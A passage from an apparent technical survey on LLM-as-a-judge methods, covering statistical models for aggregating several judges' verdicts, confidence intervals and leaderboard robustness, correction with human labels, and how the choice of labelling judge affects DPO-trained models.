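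More complex voting methods did not recover the lost accuracy. Kohli weighted each judge by its accuracy, estimated from the correct answers, and the result on RewardBench stayed at 92.7%. Dawid-Skene, a 1979 method that infers each judge's error rates from how the judges agree, gave the same figure. Earlier work had shown that weighted voting, with accurate enough weights, is the best possible method when judges' errors are independent given the correct answer. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) cites that result and proves that voting can fall short of the best method when judges depend on one another. *CARE* (2026) tries to model this dependence as hidden factors, such as verbosity, that influence all the judges.

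### The judge-aware Bradley-Terry model

Weighted voting needs weights, and a developer often has no correct answers from which to estimate them. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate the weights and the ranking together from the comparisons alone. They add one number per judge to the Bradley-Terry model:

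$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j)=\sigma\big(\gamma_k(s_i-s_j)\big)$$

The scores $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the same for every judge. The discrimination $\gamma_k$, which must be positive, measures how reliably judge $k$ prefers the higher-scoring answer for a given score gap. If answer A scores 0.5 higher than answer B, a judge with $\gamma=2$ prefers A 73% of the time and a judge with $\gamma=0.5$ prefers it 56% of the time. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, the probability of preferring either answer approaches 50%. Setting every $\gamma$ to 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

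Doubling every score and halving every $\gamma$ would leave the predictions unchanged, so the model needs a convention for the units. Xu and colleagues make the scores sum to zero and the logarithms of the $\gamma$ values sum to zero. They then look for the scores and $\gamma$ values that make the observed verdicts most probable.

The resulting fit weights each verdict by its judge's $\gamma$. If every judge compares every pair equally often, the candidates rank in order of their weighted wins. In the earlier example, the first judge gave A 15 wins, B 9 and C 6, and the second gave A 10, B 13 and C 7. With equal weights, A leads B by 25 wins to 22. B would come first only if the second judge's $\gamma$ were more than twice the first's.

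Fitting the model to these 60 verdicts instead gives the first judge about 3.5 times the second's discrimination and keeps A on top. The first judge gets more weight because its verdicts were more lopsided, which is not evidence that they were right. The model has to treat the second judge's disagreement as noise, so it predicts that this judge will prefer A to B 55% of the time, although the actual rate was only 40%.

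### Tests of judge-aware ranking

Xu and colleagues tested the model on rankings of whole language models. They used 20 judge models on UltraFeedback (a public collection of prompts and answers), 18 on a new dataset with 45 competing models, and 10 on Chatbot Arena conversations. For the 20 models in the Chatbot Arena data, the judge-aware ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.9955 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.9699 for ordinary Bradley-Terry. This corresponds to a drop in the sum of squared rank differences from about 40 to about 6.

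Both correlations are high, and the improvement comes from one set of 20 models. The paper also points out that the new method ranks GPT-4 first, while ordinary Bradley-Terry ranked it third. But GPT-4's lead over Claude-v1 was only 0.003, and each score had a margin of error of about 0.2, so the two models are effectively tied under the new method.

The weights can be very uneven. In a test with six weaker and two stronger judges, the estimates of $\gamma$ ranged from 0.046 for a distilled DeepSeek model to 3.5 for Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo. Three of the eight judges had two thirds of the total weight. Judge-aware weighting raised the Spearman correlation with the reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92, but the reference ranking came from fitting the same method to the full data, which biases the comparison in that method's favour.

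In a simulation, Xu and colleagues generated verdicts from judges with known discriminations and calculated 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true score 95% of the time. The judge-aware intervals did so at every sample size, but the ordinary Bradley-Terry intervals contained the true score less often as the number of comparisons grew.

The two judges with $\gamma=2$ and $\gamma=0.5$ show why. If each supplies half the verdicts on a true gap of 0.5, A wins 65% of the time overall, which ordinary Bradley-Terry converts into a gap of 0.60. After 100 comparisons, a typical interval runs from 0.19 to 1.01 and includes the true gap. After 10,000, it runs from 0.56 to 0.65 and misses the true gap, because more data narrows the interval without correcting its centre.

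This failure affects the size of the scores more than the order. In the simulation, every judge was equally likely to see every pair, and every judge tended to prefer the better model. Under those conditions, ordinary Bradley-Terry still finds the correct order with enough data. The failure would therefore matter little to a developer who trains on the best and worst candidates. A developer who filters pairs by the fitted margin, however, could keep or drop the wrong ones. The order is more likely to be wrong when unreliable judges handle some pairs and reliable judges handle others.

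### BT-σ and am-ELO

*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces BT-σ, which uses almost the same formula but divides the score gap by a judge-specific number $\sigma_k$ instead of multiplying it by $\gamma_k$. A small $\sigma_k$ therefore means a discriminating judge. The main difference is that Xu and colleagues use each judge's verdict, while BT-σ uses the probability that the judge assigns to each answer being better, averaged over both orders of presentation. This captures how confident the judge was, but it requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Using probabilities also lets a judge gain weight by reporting more extreme ones, even if its choices are no more accurate.

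Qian and colleagues tested the method on a task close to ranking candidates for training. Eight small open models compared 16 summaries of each of 100 articles, and the team calculated the rank correlation with human scores within each article. Fitting ordinary Bradley-Terry to the pooled probabilities, which they prove is the same as averaging the judges' probabilities first, gave a correlation of 0.494. BT-σ raised this to 0.505.

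The best of the eight judges, Gemma 2 9B, scored 0.504 on its own. On coherence it scored 0.61, higher than the full panel's 0.57 with BT-σ. As in Kohli's tests, the main advantage of a panel was that nobody had to know in advance which judge was best. BT-σ also helps with this by estimating each judge's reliability. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.72 with the judges' agreement with people, and of 0.90 with how rarely the judges' preferences formed cycles. The second correlation is higher, which suggests that BT-σ mainly detects consistency.

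In am-ELO, Liu and colleagues give each human voter a similar number, $\theta_k$, which can be negative. A negative value means the voter tends to prefer the lower-ranked model. Reversing the ranking and the sign of every $\theta$ would fit the votes equally well, so the method requires the values to sum to 1, which assumes most voters are responsible. Without this rule, five runs from different random starts produced one ranking twice and its reverse three times.

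To test whether $\theta$ could detect bad voters, Liu and colleagues corrupted the votes of up to half of all voters, for example by swapping winners and losers. Nearly all of these voters received negative values of $\theta$, and the rankings changed much less than under ordinary Elo. On the original votes from 42 people, the mean squared error in predicting votes fell only slightly, from 0.1234 to 0.1208, with an uncertainty of about 0.003 on each figure.

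### Judges with different values

All three methods assume one true order. When every $\gamma$ is positive, every judge is more likely than not to prefer the higher-scored output of any pair, so judges can differ in how noisy they are but not in what they value. If one judge prefers detail and another prefers brevity, the model can only treat one of them as less reliable.

A biased majority can therefore look like the most reliable group. Suppose three of five judges choose the longer of two answers 90% of the time, and the other two check the facts and choose the shorter, accurate answer 70% of the time. With equal weights, the longer answer gets 66% of the verdicts. The judge-aware model ranks the longer answer higher and pushes the two careful judges' discriminations towards zero, the lowest value it allows. The ranking then depends almost entirely on the three judges who favour length.

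Am-ELO is even worse for the careful judges because it gives them negative values, so each vote they cast for the accurate answer counts as evidence for the longer one. Liu and colleagues recommend warning or excluding voters with negative values. This makes sense for malicious voters, but when voters' preferences are divided, it could remove people who understood the task and wanted something else.

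Xu and colleagues acknowledge that $\gamma$ measures agreement with the fitted ranking, not correctness, and that their model ignores errors shared by similar judges. Qian and colleagues note that no method without known answers can tell a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority. Before trusting the weights, a developer can check for a biased majority by testing the judges on pairs with known answers, such as two programs of which only one passes its tests.

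Judges with different values need more than one number each. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, describe each judge and each model with a list of numbers, or vector. Leaving out ties, the chance that judge $k$ prefers model $i$ to model $j$ is

$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j)=\sigma\big(u_k\cdot(v_i-v_j)\big)$$

The vector $v_i$ describes the model's qualities, and $u_k$ describes how much weight the judge gives each one. If the qualities were accuracy and brevity, a judge with $u=(2,0)$ would consider only accuracy and a judge with $u=(0,2)$ only brevity, so they could rank the same answers in opposite orders even if neither was noisy. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the version that best predicted new verdicts often had as many dimensions as judges, but it was only slightly better than the two-dimensional version.

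To produce one ranking from judges that disagree, Chang and colleagues give more weight to judges whose own answers the panel rates highly. They assume that a model that behaves well by some standard is also a good judge of it. A developer who needs one chosen output per prompt has to make a similar decision about whose values count.

### Rotating the judges

Every method so far requires several judges to assess the same outputs, which multiplies the cost. CyclicJudge gives each answer to only one judge and rotates the judges through the dataset. Zhu and colleagues designed it to estimate a language model's average score. They break each score into five parts:

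$$X_{ij\ell}=\mu+\alpha_i+\beta_{ij}+g_\ell+\varepsilon_{ij\ell}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score that the whole panel would give the model, and $\alpha_i$ reflects how well the model does on question $i$. Similarly, $\beta_{ij}$ reflects how its $j$th answer differs from its other answers to that question. The offset $g_\ell$ is how lenient judge $\ell$ is compared with the panel, and $\varepsilon_{ij\ell}$ is everything else.

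More questions and answers reduce the random parts, but a single judge's offset stays the same however many answers it scores. If each judge scores an equal share of the answers, the offsets cancel because they sum to zero across the panel. With a fixed set of questions, the remaining variance is a sum of components divided by the total number of judge calls. The table gives those components for a panel of five, and how often the top-ranked model on MT-Bench differed from the full panel's choice.

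| Allocation | Variance components | Different winner: 5 calls per question | Different winner: 50 calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | Offset never shrinks | 51% | About 50% |
| Random judge for each answer | $\sigma_\beta^2+\sigma_g^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ | 33% | 6.7% |
| All five judges for each answer | $5\sigma_\beta^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ | 27% | 2.5% |
| Rotation | $\sigma_\beta^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ | 20% | 0.2% |

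Scoring one answer to each of MT-Bench's 80 questions takes 400 calls if all five judges score every answer. Rotating the judges takes 80 calls, the same as using a single judge, and each judge scores 16 answers. The questions have to be in random order, or one judge might receive all the mathematics questions.

Rotation also makes better use of a fixed number of calls, because five calls can cover five different answers instead of one. For Qwen's answers, the estimated variances were 0.27 between answers, 0.95 between judges and 1.49 for the remainder. Rotation would therefore match the full panel's precision with 38% fewer calls. For Gemini's and Claude's answers, the estimated variance between answers was zero, so the two methods were equally precise. The comparison doesn't account for generating the extra answers.

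The method removes only differences between the panel's judges. If all five judges favour long answers, that bias remains in the rotated average. Each judge's preference for its own answers also remains, at a fifth of its strength, because that judge is one of the five being averaged.

A developer building preference pairs should rotate judges between prompts, not between the candidates for one prompt. If a lenient judge scores one candidate and a strict judge scores another, the difference in their offsets may decide which candidate wins. When one judge scores all of a prompt's candidates, its offset shifts every score equally and doesn't change their order. Rotating judges this way takes a fifth as many calls as having all five judges score every candidate.

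With rotation, each label is only as accurate as the judge that gave it, so rotation doesn't replace voting when judges make independent mistakes. But it preserves disagreement that a vote would erase. If three of five judges always prefer detailed answers and two always prefer brief ones, a majority vote marks the detailed answer as better every time, while rotation does so in 60% of pairs.

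## How certain a ranking is

If a developer collected a judge's verdicts a second time, the ranking would probably change slightly. Error in the ranking has four sources: the prompts that happened to be in the sample, randomness in the judge's answers, the choice of judge, and a statistical model that doesn't fit how the judge behaves. Collecting more comparisons reduces the first two but not the other two, and it can make a wrong ranking look more certain.

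### What more data can reduce

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, gives a formula for the first three sources when judges score whole language models. If $k$ judges each score a model's answers to $n$ prompts $r$ times, the error variance in comparing models is

$$\frac{V_{\text{prompt}}}{n}+\frac{V_{\text{judge}}}{k}+\frac{V_{\text{both}}}{nk}+\frac{V_{\text{repeat}}}{nkr}$$

The four variances measure how much the models' relative scores change from prompt to prompt ($V_{\text{prompt}}$), from judge to judge ($V_{\text{judge}}$), with the particular combination of prompt and judge ($V_{\text{both}}$), and when the same judge scores the same answer again ($V_{\text{repeat}}$). Suppose $V_{\text{prompt}} = 0.40$, $V_{\text{judge}} = 0.02$, $V_{\text{both}} = 0.30$ and $V_{\text{repeat}} = 0.30$.

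| Design | Judge calls per model | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 prompts, one judge, one run | 30 | 0.053 |
| 30 prompts, one judge, ten runs | 300 | 0.044 |
| 300 prompts, one judge, one run | 300 | 0.023 |
| 60 prompts, five judges, one run | 300 | 0.013 |

Running the judge ten times reduces only the last term, so it helps little. Adding prompts helps more, but with one judge the variance cannot fall below 0.02. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Averaging reduces the error from prompts, wordings and repeats, but the effects of the judge model, its temperature setting and the scoring method shrink only if the developer varies them.

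Differences between judges are usually larger than one judge's randomness. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the standard deviation between three judges' scores for the same answer was 2 to 4 times the standard deviation between ten runs of one judge, so the variance was roughly 5 to 17 times as large. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reports a ratio of about 13. Some of the variation between judges comes from differences in leniency, which don't affect the order.

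*The Coin Flip Judge?* measured how often judges contradict themselves and how often they disagree with each other, using 29 pairs of good answers. Each of two judges compared every pair 50 times, and on average 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair went against its own majority. It took 11 repeats for the majority to match the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time. Three would have been enough if every pair had been equally unstable, but the judges were almost perfectly consistent on many pairs and close to guessing on a few. The two judges' majority verdicts agreed on only 76% of the pairs, and further repeats would not change that.

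A technical fault can hide the randomness. When Anand first repeated his judgments, 99.8% of the repeats were identical because the service was returning stored responses. A developer who missed this would have concluded that the judges were almost perfectly consistent.

Anand also found that reliability depends on the judging format. When six current judges scored answers one at a time, the reliability of a single judge on MT-Bench could not exceed 0.80 (1 means no error), however many prompts were used. When four judges compared answers with those of a fixed baseline model, the limit was 0.99, and he concludes that one judge is enough for pairwise comparisons. This holds for models as far apart as those he tested, whose win rates ran from 10% to 87%, but not for close models. He estimates that one judge, even with unlimited prompts, could not reliably detect a difference in win rate of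 less than about 9 points, although other subsets of his data put that limit between 5 and 13. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7 points.

When a developer ranks the answers to one prompt, there are no other prompts to average over, so the only ways to get more evidence are to run the same judge again or to add judges.

### When the model is wrong

More comparisons cannot correct a model that leaves out an important influence on the judges' choices. Ordinary Bradley-Terry intervals can miss the true scores when judges differ in reliability, and Elo ratings depend on the order of the comparisons. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated judges that favoured a position, longer answers and their own model family. When the fit ignored these biases, its 95% intervals contained the true win probability 55% of the time with 1,000 comparisons and only 36% of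 the time with 10,000, because the extra data narrowed the intervals around the wrong values. When the fit included the biases, the figure stayed close to 95% throughout.

Showing each pair in both orders only partly corrects a judge's position bias. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, and would prefer A to B 62% of the time without this bias. Averaged over both orders, A wins only about 55% of the time. A still ranks first, but the gap is much too small. Liu and colleagues show that for answers of similar quality, the gap is multiplied by about $1-D^2$, where $D$ is the judge's chance of picking the first of two equal answers minus its chance of picking the second. In this example, $D$ is 0.8 and the factor is 0.36.

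A judge-aware model weights each judge by how well it recognises quality. If the model has no term for the order in which answers are shown, it underestimates this ability in a judge with a position bias and gives that judge too little weight. On MT-Bench, adding this term moved GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of Claude-v1, as in the ranking from human votes.

### How many comparisons it takes

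In the earlier example, the first judge preferred A to B in seven of ten comparisons. The Wilson interval, a formula for proportions that works with small samples, puts the judge's true rate of preferring A between 0.40 and 0.89 with 95% confidence. On the Elo scale, that range runs from about 70 points behind B to 370 points ahead. This result doesn't establish a preference, since a judge choosing at random would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. A would have needed at least nine wins for the interval to exclude 0.5.

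The table gives the number of independent comparisons needed to distinguish a win rate from 50% at the usual 5% significance level with 80% power. Power of 80% means the test would detect a real difference of that size four times out of five.

| True win rate | Elo gap | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 147 | 47 |
| 60% | 70 | 190 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 |

Detecting a win rate half as far from 50% takes about four times as many comparisons. Training pairs are based on far fewer comparisons. In a round-robin with one verdict per pair, the judge compares the chosen and rejected outputs directly only once. Even if the chosen output won three out of three comparisons, the 95% Wilson interval for its win rate would run from 0.44 to 1, which still includes 0.5.

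### Why a dataset can tolerate wrong labels

A model can still learn a useful preference from a dataset with many wrong labels, because it learns from what many pairs have in common. Suppose the more concise answer is better in 70% of pairs, and the judge mislabels a random quarter of all pairs. The judge then chooses the concise answer in $0.7\times0.75+0.3\times0.25$, or 60%, of the pairs. In 1,000 pairs this share has a standard error of 1.5 points, so it is clearly above 50% even though about 250 labels are wrong.

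Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula:

$$p=(q_0+q_1-1)\,\theta+(1-q_0)$$

In this example, $\theta$ is the true share of pairs in which the concise answer is better, and $p$ is the share in which the judge prefers it. The judge is right with probability $q_1$ when the concise answer is better and $q_0$ when it isn't. If $q_1$ and $q_0$ are equal and above 50%, $p$ is on the same side of 50% as $\theta$ but closer to it.

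Random errors therefore weaken the preference without reversing it. In the earlier DPO example, a 70–30 preference raised the chosen output's probability relative to the rejected one's by a factor of 5.4. A 60–40 preference would raise it by a factor of 2.25.

Averaging over many pairs doesn't cancel a judge's errors when they depend on the feature being studied, such as length. Suppose the longer answer is better in 45% of pairs and the shorter answer is better in the rest. If the judge is right 90% of the time when the longer answer is better, but only 60% of the time when the shorter one is, it prefers the longer answer in 62.5% of pairs. The dataset then shows a preference for longer answers, even though shorter ones are better more often. Collecting more pairs from the same judge would only strengthen the evidence for the wrong preference.

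### Calculating an interval

The textbook confidence interval assumes a normal distribution and is unreliable with little data. After ten wins out of ten, it has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.72 to 1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested the alternatives in simulations and recommends the Wilson interval for a single proportion.

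Verdicts on the same prompt aren't independent, because they share its difficulty and often the same answers. One common remedy is a bootstrap that resamples whole prompts:

1. Draw prompts at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data.
2. Keep every verdict on each prompt drawn, and fit the ranking again.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more, and take the middle 95% of the results for each score or gap.

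In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), four models each wrote a research proposal for 200 sets of papers, which gave 1,200 comparisons, six per set. Resampling whole sets instead of single comparisons widened the confidence intervals by 11 to 27%, so the 1,200 comparisons carried only as much information as about 740 to 970 independent ones. The four models still ranked in the same order in all 10,000 resamples.

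Correcting for shared prompts can matter more when several judges assess the same answers. In the OSCAR simulation, intervals that accounted for shared prompts contained the true value 94 to 95% of the time. When intervals from the same fit treated every verdict as independent, they contained it only 83 to 84% of the time.

A developer can allow for this when planning by multiplying the required sample by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of observations per group and $\rho$ is the correlation between them (*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, 2026). With six verdicts per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the 780 comparisons in the table become 1,170. Reusing answers creates the same problem. Sood's 480 scored answers form 111,400 usable pairs, and Sood warns that an interval calculated as if these were independent would be far too narrow.

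The bootstrap also needs enough prompts. Arawjo found that most bootstrap intervals were too narrow with fewer than 100 items. A ranking of answers to a single prompt can't be bootstrapped across prompts because there is only one. Repeated verdicts on that prompt show how stable the judge is, but not whether another judge would agree.

What to resample when estimating uncertainty depends on the claim. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) resampled instructions to estimate the uncertainty in how often a judge agreed with people, and models to estimate the uncertainty in how well the judge's leaderboard matched the human one. With 20 models, one judge's leaderboard had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the human leaderboard, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.92. The other judges in the same set-up scored between 0.67 and 0.78, all inside that interval, so the study can't show which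 judge ranks models best.

### Both orders, many candidates and adaptive pairings

If a judge sees a pair in both orders, the two verdicts should count as one observation, with a value of 1, 0.5 or 0. If the verdicts always agree, the second adds no information, and counting it separately makes the interval too narrow by a factor of about 1.4. If the judge always picks whichever answer comes first, every pair is a tie, and counting the verdicts separately makes the interval too wide. Both orders are still needed, because in Anand's comparisons a model won 8.6 points more often when its answers came first, and for one model the difference was 25 points.

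Comparing more candidates creates more chances of finding a false difference. Eight candidates form 28 pairs. If all eight were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would find 1.4 false differences on average. Arawjo recommends intervals with a Šidák correction, which widens each interval so that all of them contain their true values 95% of the time. With 28 pairs, detecting a 55% win rate then takes about 1,560 comparisons per pair, twice as many as without the correction. A developer who looks only at the gap between the best and worst candidates needs even more caution, because choosing them by score exaggerates that gap.

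Adaptive pairings can also make a ranking look more certain than it is. Suppose four candidates are equally good, the judge picks winners at random, and each candidate plays two matches. A schedule fixed in advance produces exactly one undefeated candidate and one winless candidate three quarters of the time. Otherwise, either two candidates are undefeated and two are winless, or all four finish level. A Swiss tournament always produces exactly one of each, and a Bradley-Terry fit then treats that order as evidence of quality.

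*Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024), a paper on marking students' work, warns that Swiss and other adaptive schedules can greatly increase the bias in Bradley-Terry scores. These schedules also inflate the usual measures of reliability. A bootstrap doesn't fix this if it keeps the original pairings. A safer check is to compare some of the candidates again on a schedule that ignores the earlier results.

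### Removing a handful of votes

Confidence intervals describe how much a ranking would vary between random samples. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (ICLR 2026), Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) study a different kind of fragility by looking for a very small set of votes whose removal would change the top of a leaderboard.

Testing every possible set of votes to remove would take far too long. The method instead fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes and starts with the two closest models on either side of a cut-off, such as first and second place. It uses a first-order approximation to estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between them, removes the votes that support the gap most, and refits the Bradley-Terry model to check whether the order has changed. Every change it reports is therefore real, but it can miss smaller sets of votes whose removal would also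 change the order.

On Chatbot Arena, removing two of 57,477 votes, or 0.003%, changed the leader from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets strongly influence the ranking because the fitted scores make them very unlikely.

The table shows how many votes the team had to remove on each platform. The last column uses a ranking based on confidence intervals, in which several models can share first place.

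| Platform and judge | Votes | Removed to change the leader | Share of votes | Removed to change who shares first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, people | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 29 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% | 75 |
| Vision Arena, people | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 125 |
| WebDev Arena, people | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 160 |
| Search Arena, people | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 25 |
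| MT-Bench, AI | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% | 40 |
| MT-Bench, people | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 92 |

Neither human nor AI judges gave consistently more robust rankings. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because experts judged answers to carefully designed questions. But its AI-judged ranking was also more robust than those of the other platforms, so that can't be the whole explanation. MT-Bench compares only six models, and Huang and colleagues find that sensitivity depends on the gaps between scores, so a clearer lead may matter more than better judges. Rankings outside AI can also be fragile. Removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team in a ranking based on NBA results.

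The percentage of votes removed comes from a worst-case test and is not a standard error. If one model beats another 55–45, removing ten of its wins, or 10% of the votes, levels the score. If it wins 5,500–4,500, levelling the score means removing 1,000 wins, which is also 10%. But the standard error of the win rate is 5 percentage points in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so only the larger sample establishes a preference. A very small percentage means the leaders are nearly tied, however many votes there are.

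Removing comparisons at random affects a ranking much less than removing chosen ones. Removing a random 1% of Chatbot Arena's human votes, about 575, left the leader unchanged in 77 of 100 trials. On every other platform tested, the leader stayed the same in all 100.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

A small sample of human labels can correct a judge's average error. The method from Lee and colleagues reverses their formula for $p$:

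$$\theta=\frac{p-(1-q_0)}{q_1-(1-q_0)}$$

Suppose a judge prefers model A's answers to model B's on 62% of 10,000 prompts. People also label 200 pairs, and the judge agrees with them on 90 of the 100 where they prefer A's answer and 70 of the 100 where they prefer B's. The judge therefore prefers A's answer in 30% of the pairs where people prefer B's, and A's corrected win rate is $(0.62-0.30)/(0.90-0.30)$, or about 53%.

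The correction also widens the interval from 61–63% to 44–62%. The interval now includes 50%, so A may not be better. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels, so collecting more AI verdicts would hardly narrow it.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on win rates for six Chatbot Arena models, using a tenth of the human votes for the correction. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95 to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), uncorrected intervals never contained the true win rate when the judge's bias was large.

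Using the human labels alone is sometimes better. In the example, 200 labels on randomly chosen prompts would give a margin of about 7 points, compared with 9 for the corrected estimate. When two models are evenly matched, a judge has to be right about 85% of the time in both directions before this correction beats human labels alone. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini reached that accuracy on AlpacaEval. The method also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled pairs as on the rest. If the labelled pairs are easier, the correction will be too small.

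Prediction-powered inference, which Arawjo's software uses, instead takes the judge's average over all the prompts and adds the average difference between the human and AI verdicts on the labelled ones. A weight reduces the judge's influence when its verdicts predict the human labels poorly. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), giving weak judges full weight made the estimate's standard deviation up to 1.8 times that of human labels alone. With a tuned weight, the estimate was about as precise as one from human labels alone.

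Judges that correlate more strongly with people save more human labelling. According to Arawjo, when the squared correlation is 0.4, using the correction is equivalent to having about 1.5 times as many human labels. He advises against using the judge when the squared correlation is below 0.2. His software requires at least 15 human labels, and people have to label a random sample of items rather than a convenient one.

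These methods correct an average and can't identify which training pairs have the wrong label. For a preference dataset, the human labels are more useful for finding consistent biases. A developer can calculate the judge's accuracy separately for pairs where people prefer the longer answer and pairs where they prefer the shorter one. In the earlier example with answers of different lengths, these accuracies would be 90% and 60%.

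## What the choice of judge does to the trained model

Training on labels from two judges can produce similar models even when the judges disagree on many pairs. To measure the judge's effect, a developer has to train a separate model on each judge's labels for the same prompts and outputs.

### The same outputs under five judges

Lambert and colleagues ran this test while choosing a judge for Tülu 3. Five AI judges rated the same responses to 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, and the team trained a model with DPO on each set of labels. The table gives the average score over twelve benchmarks and the scores on three of them: MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval (following exact instructions) and AlpacaEval.

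| Labelling judge | Average | MMLU | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 64.8 | 60.4 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 64.8 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 64.6 | 59.9 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 | 64.4 | 60.1 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 64.3 | 58.2 | 18.6 |

Lambert and colleagues conclude that the judges perform similarly, and they chose GPT-4o partly for its price and convenience. The averages differ by 0.7 points, which could be chance, since there is only one result per judge. AlpacaEval scores varied most, from 18.6 to 21.5. That gap could also be chance, because a win rate near 20% on its 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

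The gap between judges looks larger when compared with the gain from DPO at this stage. In a related test on UltraFeedback, the best DPO settings raised an early Tülu model's average from 55.7 to 57.3. If the judge comparison started from a similar model, using the worst judge instead of the best would have removed nearly half of that gain.

The judges were also similar. Three came from OpenAI, the other two were different sizes of the same Llama model, and all five used the same rating method. The benchmark scores don't show how many labels the judges disagreed on.

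Most of the benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning and code, and their scores may barely respond to preference labels. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller Llama model. This raised its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3, while training with every label reversed lowered it from 63.9 to 63.2. If reversing every label moves the average by only 1.1 points, a small gap between models trained on two judges' labels is weak evidence that the labels are interchangeable.

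Style can change far more. In another of their experiments, Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 bold headings per answer before training. After DPO on pairs where the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two, it wrote 81.1, but only 1.1 when the labels were reversed. A real judge would not choose the answer with more headings every time, so its effect on style would be weaker, and a knowledge benchmark might not detect it.

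Geng and colleagues also ran a test similar to the Tülu test. They paired answers from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters with answers from one half its size, and always marked the larger model's answer as better. GPT-4o then relabelled the pairs using Tülu 3's rating method, and its labels matched this rule on 80.5% of pairs. Training the same Tülu model on the rule's labels raised its average on eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, while training it on GPT-4o's labels instead raised the average to 62.9.

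Reversing almost a fifth of the labels therefore made little difference to the average, but some individual scores changed more. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels scored 62.4 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 57.7 for the model trained on the rule's labels, but 40.6 on the MATH benchmark, compared with 42.6. The paper also names AlpacaEval 2 as a benchmark where the results were not similar. In Huang and Goyal's experiment, described earlier, training on labels that always favoured one model gave much worse results on AlpacaEval than training on labels chosen separately for each pair, so such a rule cannot always safely replace a judge.

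### Cases where the judge mattered

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, compared GPT-4o with RISE-32B, a judge they trained. The model being tuned with DPO wrote 16 responses to each prompt, the judge compared them in a knockout tournament, and the two best and two worst responses formed the training pairs. On AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark scored out of 10, the model scored 7.20 before DPO, 7.40 after training on GPT-4o's labels and 7.60 after training on RISE-32B's. RISE-32B was also more accurate on RewardBench, scoring 92.7% to GPT-4o's 86.7%.

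The size of this advantage is doubtful. AlignBench has two parts, language and reasoning, and in all three cases the reported overall score is lower than both parts, which is impossible for an average of the two. The model trained on RISE-32B's labels led by only 0.02 and 0.11 points on the two parts. GPT-4o graded the answers, but it was also one of the two labelling judges, and the other, RISE-32B, had learned to judge partly from judgments that GPT-4o wrote. Even so, GPT-4o did not give higher scores to the model trained on its own labels.

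A larger difference appears when the judge that supplied the labels also scores the trained model. For *CodeUltraFeedback* (2024), Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo rate four answers to each of 10,000 coding instructions on qualities such as readability. They trained a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama model first to imitate GPT-4's answers, then with DPO on the highest- and lowest-rated answers. Two judges scored the results out of 10 on 500 instructions, using the same reference answers.

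| Model | Score from GPT-3.5-Turbo (labelling judge) | Score from GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 5.46 | 4.72 |
| After imitation | 5.83 | 5.84 |
| After imitation and DPO | 7.08 | 5.85 |
| WizardCoder 33B, for comparison | 6.26 | 6.75 |

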